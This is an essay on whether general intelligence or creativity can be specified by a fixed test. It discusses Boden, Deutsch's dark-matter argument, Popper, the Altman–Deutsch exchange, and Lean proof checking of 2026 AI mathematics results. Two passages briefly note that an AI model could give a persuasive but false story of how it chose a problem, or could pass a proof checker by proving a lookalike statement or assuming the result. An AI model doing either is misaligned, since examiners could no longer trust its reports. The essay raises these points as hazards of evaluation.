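# Whether general intelligence or creativity can be specified by a fixed test in advance

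## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether anyone can specify in advance what would show that a machine is creative or generally intelligent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with roughly the breadth and adaptability of human thought. Many of the largest AI organisations hope to build one within a decade, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), and they will need a way to tell whether they have succeeded. The difficulty is easiest to see by comparing two programs a customer might order from a programmer, one that sorts a list and one that produces an important new idea.

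The customer can define success for the sorting program today. Let A be the list that goes in and B the list that comes out. B must be in order, so that B[i] ≤ B[j] whenever i < j, and it must be a permutation of A, with the same items, each appearing as many times as before. The University of Texas at Austin's *Specifications for a Sorting Program* builds its definition from these two conditions. Leaving one out is a well-known mistake. The University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* points out that a program that ignores the list and overwrites it with 1, 2, 3 and so on meets the ordering condition. Adding the permutation condition fixes this, and the fix is easy because everybody already knows what a sorted list looks like.

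A customer who orders an important new idea has no such picture to work from. She can name a subject and say that the idea should matter, but if she could describe it closely enough for a program to match it, she would already have it. The physicist David Deutsch has built an argument about AGI on this point. It seems that success can be defined only once the idea exists. Whether that is right, and what it would mean for testing AGI, depends on the meaning of several terms that people often use loosely.

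### Criteria, specifications and tests

A criterion is a stated condition that decides whether an output or a system counts as a success. In the strictest kind of definition, each criterion is necessary and all of them together are sufficient. *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research*, a paper on how researchers define and assess creativity, uses the stock example of a bachelor, defined as a human male who has never married. A specification is a statement, written before the program, of what the program must output for each input.

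A specification covers every possible input, but a test covers only the inputs somebody tries. This gap exists even for sorting, where the meaning of the task is not in doubt. TimSort, which Tim Peters designed in 2002, is the default sorting program in Java, Android and Python, and de Gouw and de Boer estimate that billions of devices use it. They tried to prove the program correct and failed because it had a bug. According to CWI, the Dutch research institute where de Boer headed the Formal Methods group, it crashed on large inputs with a particular kind of order, and an earlier fix had been wrong. *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015) gives a repaired version and a machine-checked proof that the bug is gone. Years of use on billions of devices had not established that the program always sorted correctly.

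A fixed test is one whose designer settles the tasks (or the way of drawing them), the scoring and the pass mark before the system that will take it exists. The Turing test of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation, was an early step towards one. Designers can settle or leave open each of five parts:

- the quality they want to measure, such as reasoning or creativity;
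- the tasks, or the way of drawing them, which a designer can fix while keeping every single task secret;
- the scoring, whether by an answer key, a program that checks answers, a written rubric or a panel of judges;
- the pass mark, which may be a number or a comparison with people;
- the conditions, such as the instructions, the form of the answers and the tools the candidate may use.

Two recent proposals for measuring AGI fix different parts of the test, and neither fixes all of them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines the quality to be measured as the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities worth 10% each and sets the pass mark at 100%. It specifies the tasks only partly, describing many kinds and letting testers add the best evaluations available at the time. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell,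 Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, is stricter about testing conditions and says that people and machines should get the same instructions, response format and tools. It would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. But it names no score that would prove AGI, and it holds that even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten of the faculties it lists would need further scrutiny.

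A designer can settle all five parts and still have a bad test. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. Burnell and colleagues warn of tasks that fail to isolate the faculty being tested, and of contaminated data, which a system may have seen before the test. Creativity tests are particularly prone to the first problem. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) combine 78 existing data sets into one large creativity test for AI models. They think it plausible that many "creativity" benchmarks really measure the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Psychologists have long used the term "criterion problem" for the question of whether a creativity test uses the right criteria. *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* traces it to a series of conferences in Utah in the late 1950s and 1960s.

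### Boden's account of creativity

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), this definition is so widely accepted that psychologists call it the standard definition. Newness alone is not enough, since 7,363,474 is an original answer to "How much is 12 + 12?" but nobody would call it creative. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden adds that creative ideas and artefacts must also be surprising.

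US patent law uses a different list, requiring an invention to be statutory, novel, non-obvious and valuable. The psychologist Robert Weisberg drops value and asks only that the product be new and that its maker produced it intentionally. He has acknowledged that anything new that someone makes on purpose then counts as creative, even if it is of no value to anyone. The choice of definition matters for testing because an examiner can check newness immediately, as far as the records allow, while value may take years to show. A definition without value would therefore remove much of the difficulty, but it would also count many products of no value as creative.

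Boden distinguishes two meanings of "new". A psychologically creative idea is new to the person who has it, however many people had it before. A historically creative idea is one that, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had before. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The comparison is not historically creative, because Shakespeare made it first. Boden still counts it as truly imaginative, unless an adult had been suggesting its parts to her.

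An examiner who wants to test only psychological creativity can therefore use good ideas that the candidate has not encountered as an answer key, although it is difficult to show that a language model trained on much of the internet has not encountered them. No such answer key exists for historical creativity.

Boden also divides creativity into three kinds by how ideas arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way; Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, gives the example of William Harvey, who described the heart as a pump. The other two kinds depend on what she calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thinking with its own rules, such as a school of painting or a branch of chemistry. Exploratory creativity finds something new that the rules already allow. When Dickens put seven adjectives before a noun to describe Scrooge, he was exploring English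 grammar, which sets no limit on their number. Transformational creativity changes the rules, allowing ideas that the old rules made impossible. If organic molecules are basically strings of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that the string could close on itself, which opened up aromatic chemistry.

Some of these kinds of creativity are probably harder to test for than others. While the rules of a style stay fixed, an examiner who can state them can at least check that a new piece belongs to the style. A transformation breaks some of the rules the examiner would have used. For example, a chemist who required every molecule to be an open string would have marked down the benzene ring. Boden warns, however, that no clear line separates exploration from transformation, because even a trivial change of rule permits something that was not possible before. Somebody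 has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. She also prefers to ask how creative an idea is, and in which ways, rather than whether it is creative. On that view, any single pass mark is somewhat arbitrary.

### General intelligence and the place of creativity in it

Burnell and colleagues trace the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book Ben Goertzel was preparing. The book's definition goes beyond any list of tasks a designer could draw up, since it includes learning to solve problems that the systems "didn't know about at the time of their creation". Later definitions differ mostly in how capable a system must be. Hendrycks and colleagues require the abilities of a well-educated adult, while Genewein and colleagues require only roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks.

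Creativity has been one of AI's aims from the start. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, often remembered as the birth of the field, listed "creativity," "invention," and "discovery" among its goals. Boden argues that creativity rests on everyday abilities such as conceptual thinking, perception and memory, rather than on a special faculty of a gifted few. If so, a system without any creativity would lack part of ordinary intelligence.

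For a similar reason, Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out of their ten faculties. They write that novelty and quality may simply be general features of intelligent behaviour, and that judgements of quality are subjective and vary between fields, especially when work has entirely new features. They propose measuring some of the processes behind creativity, such as cognitive flexibility (the ability to switch between ways of thinking and produce many distinct ideas). Hendrycks and colleagues list the rapid production of ideas as part of memory retrieval. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models already have general intelligence. Johnson says in the University of California's account of their essay that they count creative tasks as part of the breadth of general intelligence, but put revolutionary scientific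 breakthroughs in a superhuman tier that few people reach.

Some statistical evidence favours treating creativity as something distinct. Beaty and colleagues tested 83 models on six kinds of creative task and found that a single creativity factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance in scores. The factor correlated with general knowledge and reasoning but remained separable from both. However, the result depends on the quality of the tests, and the same researchers found creativity to be less general in people than in models when they used five tasks.

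Much of the disagreement seems to come from the two meanings of "new". Few of these authors would deny that a generally intelligent system should have ideas that are new to it. They disagree about whether it also needs historical creativity. A definition that sets the bar at the median adult can hardly require that, since most adults do little that is both valuable and new to the world.

### Four claims

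People who doubt that a fixed test could capture creativity or general intelligence may be making any of four claims, and they often don't distinguish between them.

- The listing claim: nobody can list the acceptable creative outputs beforehand, because listing them would already be creating them.
- The hindsight claim: people recognise creative value, or that value comes to exist, only after the work has had its effects.
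- The rule claim: no rule that anyone could state beforehand separates creative work from the rest.
- The test claim: no finite fixed test can establish that a system is generally intelligent.

Someone can accept one of these and reject the others. Suppose that a mathematician offers a prize for a proof of an unproved conjecture. She cannot write out the acceptable proofs, or she would not need to offer the prize. A proof-checking program can nevertheless go through each formal submission line by line and accept or reject it, using rules that programmers wrote before anybody found the proof. Here the outputs are impossible to list and easy to check, so the listing claim gives no support to the rule claim. (The program decides only whether the proof is correct. The mathematician settled the value of a proof when she chose the conjecture.)

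People may be slow to recognise the value of an idea even when a rule could have identified it. Ignaz Semmelweis said that doctors could prevent puerperal fever, an infection that killed women after childbirth, by washing their hands. His contemporaries reviled him for it, and Boden names him among those whose ideas were recognised only later. Yet anyone at the time could have stated a rule that would have picked out his idea: compare deaths among mothers whose doctors wash their hands with deaths among mothers whose doctors do not. Conversely, an audience can laugh at a good joke at once but be unable to state a rule that separates it from a bad one.

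The test claim is the least connected to the other claims. TimSort's history shows that a finite number of successful runs can fail to establish even something as well defined as sorting, so the test claim might be true for reasons unrelated to creativity, at least if "establish" means proof. A person could also accept the listing, hindsight and rule claims but reject the test claim, either by holding that general intelligence does not include historical creativity, or by holding that a test can rely on signs of creative ability without waiting for its greatest products, as Burnell and colleagues do with cognitive flexibility.

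## Deutsch's argument that a creative program cannot be specified by its outputs

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, defended the listing claim in "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay in the magazine *Aeon*. The Oxford Martin School (2012) carries an abridged version. Deutsch extended the argument in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), a chapter in John Brockman's edited collection on AI.

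Deutsch has no doubt that a machine could be creative, because a brain is a physical object, and a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can in principle emulate anything that the laws of physics require a physical object to do. But in the Oxford Martin School version, he disputes that programmers can build an AGI the way they build other software. He thinks an AGI's defining ability is to create new explanations, which people do by guessing and then criticising their guesses.

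### From temperature conversion to dark matter

Deutsch begins with a program that converts temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A customer could specify it with a table that lists the correct output for every temperature the program has to handle, such as 32 for 0 and 212 for 100. She doesn't need the shorter formula, F = 9C/5 + 32, because the table is enough to check whether the program is right. The programmers can produce the listed outputs in any way they like.

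Suppose that the customer now wants a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen matter whose existence astronomers infer from its gravitational pull. In a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, Deutsch asks what would happen if she gave the programmers a similar list. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. The customer wants an explanation that nobody has yet created.
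2. To list the acceptable explanations, she would have to create them herself.
3. They would then no longer be new, so a program that printed one of them would not meet her requirement.
4. Therefore no list of outputs can specify the program she wants.

Deutsch concludes that only an algorithm with the right functionality would suffice, and that writing it is the job the programmers were hired to do. If they made the discovery themselves and hid it in the program, the creative work would be theirs rather than the program's.

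The four steps seem sound and are nearly true by definition. But they depend on the customer wanting historical creativity. If the ideas need only be new to the program, a list can still be used to check them.

Deutsch counts ordinary learning as creative, along with great discoveries. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* he argues that children need creativity to learn a language, and that early humans needed it to copy one another's skills. For example, someone who watches a neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what the groove is for. In cases like these, other people already know what a successful learner will say or do, so they could list many of the acceptable outputs.

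Deutsch has a different argument in reply, that a program might produce the listed outputs without having learned anything. One commenter on *Why no AGI?* (2015), a Conscious Entities blog post about Deutsch's essay, imagines a box that holds a prepared response to every possible input, and would not call it intelligent. A list of outputs therefore cannot specify creativity, even when someone can write the list. But this is a problem of construct validity, and it would also arise for abilities that don't involve the unknown, such as mental arithmetic.

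The argument is weaker where it moves from the claim that no one can list the outputs to the claim that only the algorithm can specify the program. This step assumes that a customer who cannot list the outputs has no other way to specify them. The sorting program is a counterexample, because two conditions define success without anyone listing the sorted lists. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion raised a similar objection, proposing one program to generate hypotheses about dark matter and another to check them against the data. The dark matter argument does not rule out such checking, though how far it can go is a separate question.

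### Two ideas from Popper

Deutsch takes much of his theory of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists propose theories as guesses and use observations to find the mistakes, rather than deriving theories from observations. It follows that no procedure can establish that a theory is true or, Deutsch adds, even that it is probably true. He applies the same point to objectives, since they are also ideas, which a thinker creates and revises while looking for an answer. An objective that an examiner fixes in advance is therefore also a guess, and the best candidate might have good reason to reject it.

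For example, a physicist who sets out to explain dark matter could conclude that it doesn't exist and that the law of gravity needs changing. Her answer might be a great discovery, but an examiner who had asked which particle dark matter is made of would have to fail it.

On Deutsch's view, truth would also be the wrong standard for an answer key. *The worldview of David Deutsch* reproduces a passage in which he expects later theories to replace all of today's best theories of fundamental physics, which means that today's are false. He still counts them as our deepest knowledge of physics, because the aim of science is to create explanatory power.

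But examiners can judge success without a criterion of truth. They can ask whether a theory fits the measurements or predicts something its rivals do not. Popper himself wanted scientists to say beforehand which observations would count against a theory, and that is a fixed criterion of failure. His philosophy implies that any criterion examiners choose may turn out to be mistaken, but not that they should do without one.

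The other idea is that nobody can predict future knowledge. Popper argued for this briefly in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to forecast its course. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history. The argument depends mainly on the second premise. If we could say today what we will first discover tomorrow, we would have discovered it today. Popper thought he could prove that no scientific predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

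Deutsch's dark matter argument has the same structure, but it concerns specifying a program's outputs instead of forecasting a discovery. Listing the acceptable explanations would amount to predicting the discovery in full. Deutsch made a related claim in 2019 that, without running an AGI program, nobody could prove from its initial state what it will never think.

Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but not predicting other things about it. Nobody in 1930 could have described the polio vaccine, but any doctor could have said that it would have to protect children from polio. Similarly, the customer who wants dark matter explained cannot describe the explanation, but she knows some of the facts it must account for, such as the speeds at which galaxies rotate. It is much less clear than with a vaccine whether those facts are enough to tell a good explanation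 from a bad one.

### Judges, disobedience and fixed objectives

Deutsch writes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that an AGI has "no fixed, testable criterion" for a successful output, whatever the input. This claim is broader than the dark matter argument, which rules out lists. His main support for it is that a thinking being is free to choose its own aims.

Deutsch illustrates this with chess. The possible continuations from any position form a finite tree, and a chess program searches it for one that leads to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. The tree is far too large to search completely. He says every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from further narrowing the search to the branches likely to reach that goal. An AGI could also learn to win, but it could decide mid-game to play the most interesting continuation instead, invent a new game, or refuse to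 play. An examiner who counted wins would record all of these as failures.

Human examiners have the same difficulty with bored or rebellious pupils, and it does not make examinations worthless. An examiner learns very little when a candidate refuses to play a game, but she still learns that it can play if it beats strong opponents. The freedom that Deutsch describes therefore makes failure hard to interpret, but weakens the evidence from success much less.

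Deutsch then considers two tests that might seem better suited to an AGI. One is the Turing test, and he objects that it needs a judge who can already think. In "Creative Blocks" he used this objection against evolutionary algorithms, which produce many variants of a program, keep those that score best and repeat the process. Programmers could not automate the scoring, because an automatic judge would itself have to be an AGI. In the 2019 chapter he imagines avoiding this problem with a vast internet project in which human judges talk to a program until it becomes an AGI. That would work only if programs that kept the judges unsure for longer were closer to being people, and Deutsch sees no reason to expect this.

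This is an objection to using the Turing test as a tool for building an AGI. It is hardly an objection to using it as an examination, since plenty of thinking judges are available. (How machines have actually fared in Turing tests is another matter.)

The other test is for disobedience, which Deutsch regards as essential to thinking. He asks the reader to imagine it as a compulsory school subject, with daily lessons and a test at the end of term. This is paradoxical because a pupil who disobeys in order to pass is doing what the school requires. An observer could avoid the paradox by watching for refusals that nobody had asked for. But she would need to know the candidate's reasons to tell a considered refusal from a malfunction, since a program that crashed at every question would also fail to do as it was told.

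Deutsch concludes that programmers will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. He expects that any testing during the creation of an AGI may be counterproductive or even immoral, as he thinks it is in the education of children.

Part of the case for this conclusion is moral. Deutsch regards an AGI as a person, and he thinks that a stream of externally imposed rewards and punishments would poison its thinking. This gives programmers a reason to stop using rewards and punishments once a person exists, but no reason to avoid them before then. Deutsch accepts that directing a present-day AI more narrowly towards a fixed goal does not harm it.

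The claim that the technique could not succeed is harder to defend because of Deutsch's account of human evolution. He writes that, as far as anyone knows, thinking has begun only once, among our ancestors. In his account, the ability to innovate could have given them little or no evolutionary advantage, since progress was too slow for anyone to benefit from it within a lifetime. Natural selection favoured the preservation of cultural knowledge instead. If so, general intelligence arose from a process in which success meant only survival and reproduction, and creativity was never specified. Training towards one objective may then produce abilities that are not part of the objective.

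Deutsch considers evolving an AGI from simpler programs in a virtual environment. He objects that, if it succeeded, it would be the most immoral experiment in history because of the suffering along the way, and that nobody knows how to prevent the resulting minds from settling into a static culture that suppresses new ideas. These are serious reasons not to try it, but they don't show that it couldn't work.

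### Recognising what nobody could specify

Deutsch shares Turing's supposition that "we'll know an AGI when we see one", but he says this partial ability to recognise success won't help anyone create the program. This concession limits what his argument can show about testing, because he argues against specifying an AGI and largely doesn't dispute that we could recognise one.

Unlike a programmer, who has to know what to build before it exists, an examiner can wait until there is something to examine. The customer who could not have listed the acceptable explanations of dark matter may still recognize a good one when they read it.

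The dark matter argument supports the listing claim well, provided that the creativity in question is historical. It does not support the hindsight claim, because the customer might recognise a good explanation as soon as she reads it. It does not establish the rule claim either. Deutsch asserts something close to that claim when he says that an AGI has no fixed criterion of success, but he supports it with what he says about truth and freedom. On the test claim, someone who expects to recognise an AGI on sight can hardly believe that finite evidence is never enough. He could still deny that a test with fixed scoring would be enough, since his recognition relies on a judge who thinks.

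### Whether the account is too vague

Critics have complained that Deutsch never says clearly enough what creativity is. Conscious Entities points out that the number of possible hypotheses about any set of facts is very large, perhaps infinite, and that a follower of Popper must still decide which to consider. The phrase "conjecture and criticism" names the two stages but doesn't explain how a person carries out either.

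The vagueness also makes the account difficult to refute. If a program produced a good new theory, a defender of Deutsch could say that its programmers had hidden the essential ideas in it, and if it failed, that it lacked creativity. This would be an awkward position for an admirer of Popper, who thought that a scientific theory must be refutable.

Deutsch could answer that he is offering philosophy, not a finished scientific theory. He says that no one yet knows how brains do what they do, and that clearing away the misconceptions will not by itself supply the answer. Popper, too, thought that people could criticise a philosophical position by argument even where no experiment could refute it. This reply is fair, but it means that the account gives little guidance to anyone deciding whether a particular system is creative.

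A more substantial answer uses Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is "hard to vary". In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he compares two explanations of the seasons. The Greek myth of Persephone attributes winter to a goddess's sadness, and a storyteller could replace nearly every detail and still account for winter. The modern explanation relies on the tilt of the Earth's axis. Anyone who changes or drops the tilt can no longer explain why the northern and southern hemispheres have opposite seasons.

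*Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) explores how researchers might formalise the property of being hard to vary, so that they could measure it in AI systems. Its author knew of no earlier published attempt. Success would largely answer the charge of vagueness, but it would create a new difficulty for Deutsch, because examiners could write down the measure before they had seen the explanation. Making his account of good explanations more precise therefore brings it closer to supplying the kind of criterion that he says an AGI cannot have.

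### Whether creativity is only search

In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, one commenter rejects the idea that creativity is mysterious and argues that it is search, guided by experience of similar problems. He compares beginners at chess, who consider many moves and find most of them terrible, with grandmasters, who rely more on memory. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no search method beats any other when results are averaged over all possible problems. A method can do better only by exploiting what the problems it meets have in common, and it needs experience to do that. On this view, AGI requires better engineering and does not need the philosophical breakthrough that Deutsch thinks is necessary.

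Other participants thought this was correct but unhelpful. One compared it to saying that dark matter is "just physics". Another said nobody learns much from defining sculpture as the search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms.

Deutsch accepts most of the objection. He agrees that a person's quest for understanding is, in the broadest sense, a search through a space of ideas too large to explore completely, but he denies that the search has a predetermined objective. A chess program starts with a definition of checkmate, whereas a thinker partly works out what she is looking for as she searches.

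Deutsch also denies that Bayesian updating, the standard method of revising probabilities as evidence comes in, is enough. It can choose among existing guesses or adjust them, but it cannot produce a new one. His critics in the LessWrong discussion reply that he has overlooked Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that starts with every hypothesis a computer program could express and favours the simple ones that fit the data, so it never has to invent a hypothesis. But no computer can carry out the scheme exactly, and any practical version has to select which hypotheses to examine. The question of how a finite thinker makes that selection well is very close to the one Deutsch says nobody has answered.

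The disagreement seems to depend on whether a thinker changes only her smaller aims or her larger ones too. A physicist may take up and abandon dozens of smaller aims while keeping the larger aim of explaining certain measurements. A fixed larger aim may be all an examiner needs if she is interested in a single problem. Deutsch's reply is stronger for general intelligence as a whole, because a general thinker also decides which problems deserve attention, and no single objective obviously covers that.

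### The exchange with Sam Altman

Deutsch had the chance to apply his view to a concrete proposal in a conversation with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates the conversation to September 24, 2025. According to Telecomlive's *Would that be enough to convince you*, Altman was at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer to collect an award. His host, Mathias Döpfner, asked him about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch, its author, live from Oxford.

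Altman mentioned Einstein's general relativity, which physicists have been trying for about a century to reconcile with quantum mechanics in a theory of quantum gravity. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports that he then asked Deutsch to suppose that in a few years GPT-8, a future OpenAI model, had worked out quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so, including why it had chosen this problem. Deutsch accepted that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

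Deutsch wanted the model's story because of what he thinks intelligence is. He said we know that people are general intelligences "by telling their story". In his view, human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations, and only secondarily of turning them into actions. A theory of quantum gravity alone would not show who chose the problem or where the decisive ideas came from. The programmers might have supplied those ideas, as in his example of discoveries hidden in a program. An account of why the model took up the problem, what it guessed and why it rejected its earlier guesses would make that less likely.

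Deutsch's answer is consistent with most of his earlier writing. He did not list acceptable theories of quantum gravity, but relied on people to recognise a good theory and a credible story once they had them. Telecomlive reports that the two men agreed on a new test for AI, which is only loosely accurate, because they named a task and a rough standard of success but left the scoring to whoever would judge the theory and the story. Success would also be much stronger evidence of general intelligence than failure would be of its absence, since no human has solved quantum gravity and Deutsch does not doubt that humans are generally intelligent.

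The exchange fits less well with Deutsch's claim that programmers must stop training programs to meet testable objectives. Developers train GPT models to meet such objectives, beginning with predicting the next piece of text. If a later GPT model could give convincing evidence of general intelligence, this kind of training might lead to AGI. Deutsch can reply that he was answering a hypothetical question and does not expect this to happen. But that would be a prediction about what the training can achieve, and the result Altman proposed would count against it.

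Naming quantum gravity as the proof of AGI also creates a difficulty, because it gives developers a strong reason to set their models to work on it. If a model then succeeded, any claim that it had chosen the problem for its own reasons would be false. It might still produce a persuasive story, since language models are good at writing them, and people also often give mistaken accounts of how they reached a conclusion. A careful judge would want to compare the story with records of the work, and would probably be more impressed by a discovery that nobody had asked for.

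## Checking an answer without knowing it beforehand

The customer in Deutsch's dark matter example cannot list the explanations she would accept, but she may still be able to define success by stating a condition. People can state a condition without knowing anything that meets it, even in simple arithmetic.

Suppose she asks for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8051. She doesn't need to know the answer. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order won't find a factor until the twenty-third prime, 83, but anyone given the answer 83 and 97 can check it with one multiplication. The condition still has to be complete, as with the sorting program. If she forgot to say "greater than 1", she would have to accept 1 and 8051.

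She could have found these factors herself in a few minutes, so Deutsch might reply that the example involves no creativity. An unproved mathematical conjecture is a harder case, because nobody knows whether a proof exists, let alone what it says. A program that printed every possible text in order of length would eventually print a proof if one existed. The mathematician Daniel Litt uses the image of a library that holds every possible book, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). Such a library is useless to a reader who cannot tell the proof from the nonsense around it, but a program called a proof checker can tell them apart.

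### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. To use a proof checker, someone has to write both the statement and the proof in a formal language. The checker then confirms that every step follows by fixed rules. Lean, a widely used checker, treats a statement as a type of object and a proof as a program that builds an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking the proof then resembles the routine check that a program never receives a word where it needs a number.

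A small part of Lean's code, the kernel, checks each proof. The outcome of the check does not depend on where the proof came from, so an AI model can make thousands of bad guesses without harming the final result. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another.

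A submission can also pass without proving the conjecture. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain that it could prove a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or assume the result as an axiom. To prevent this, they use a program called Comparator, which requires the submission to prove exactly the same statement as a trusted copy, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and replays the whole proof through the kernel.

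Comparator cannot establish that the trusted copy matches what mathematicians meant. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed a problem about the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with more than one meaning. An AI system disproved one part of the problem under one meaning and proved it under another, and that part remains open under a third. Both results are correct, so someone has to decide which meaning Erdős intended.

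Lean's largest test came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, which would mean that the number of primes stays as close as possible to a well-known estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read.

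A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds: the formal statement was correct, the code compiled, the code proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted it. Software could do most of this work, but confirming that the formal statement was correct depended on experts in Lean and number theory, who had vetted it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he ran his own checks, including one with a separately written kernel, and found no errors. Mathematicians had therefore defined success before they had a proof, and they could apply that definition within a day of receiving one.

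### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has built a test on the same principle. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures for it from problems still open in August 2026. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and required that a human's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model solves one by proving either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and can use an offline collection of mathematics papers but not the internet.

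The test gives credit only for proofs, which nobody could list in advance. The possible answers to these problems are easy to list, since each conjecture is either true or false (unless Lean's axioms cannot settle it), and random guessing would get about half of them right. One famous problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians already know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7.

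A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five. The attempts together cost over $220,000. The number of solved problems then rose quickly, reaching 17 by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that also counts solutions by other people and systems. Many of the 17 came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

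One of Astra's five solutions settled a question that Erdős had worked on since 1931, when he was 18. Take n positive whole numbers, none larger than N, such that no two different selections from them have the same sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property. Erdős conjectured that N can never be much smaller than it is for the powers of two, or more exactly that N ≥ c·2ⁿ for some fixed c > 0. Astra disproved this by showing that, however small a positive number ε is, some set with the property has N ≤ ε·2ⁿ. (This solution cost $405, so it does not count towards the official score.)

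Deutsch warns that any objective is itself a guess that a good thinker may have reason to reject. Bloom's test allows for this in the simplest case, because a model that disproves the conjecture gets full credit. But a model would score nothing for proving that the conjecture implies a famous unsolved problem, even though mathematicians would often accept such a proof as the definitive result on the conjecture.

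The test can also fail a model that has found a correct argument but cannot put it into Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May, its proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. Other checkers are less reliable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page describes an earlier Epoch set whose problems ask for objects such as a curve with a particular property. A program written for each problem checks the answers. Epoch removed two problems in July because their programs could not detect correct solutions reliably enough.

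### The claims of September to November 2026

The best-known AI result of the autumn concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow governed by these equations can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that it can. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

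OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof for what Genewein and colleagues call the "forced" problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes the company as saying that the result resolves the official prize problem by establishing two of the statements in its formulation, and that the company does not intend to claim the prize.

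Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the result because the Lean code compiles. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem therefore looks secure, but the argument in the paper may differ from the one the computer checked.

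Outsiders can check some of the other claims much more fully than others. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* covers the two claims from 20 November.

| Claim | What is public | Latest reported standing |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, 8 September) | A paper and a Lean proof | The Lean proof compiles and mathematicians think it correct, but the paper does not match it |
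| Over 700 proofs on many subjects (OpenAI, October) | Manuscripts, many with Lean proofs | Programs can check the Lean proofs; the rest need expert readers |
| The Kakeya conjecture, about turning a needle in a small space, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about the speed of algorithms (OpenAI, 26 October) | The model's output | Experts can study both results |
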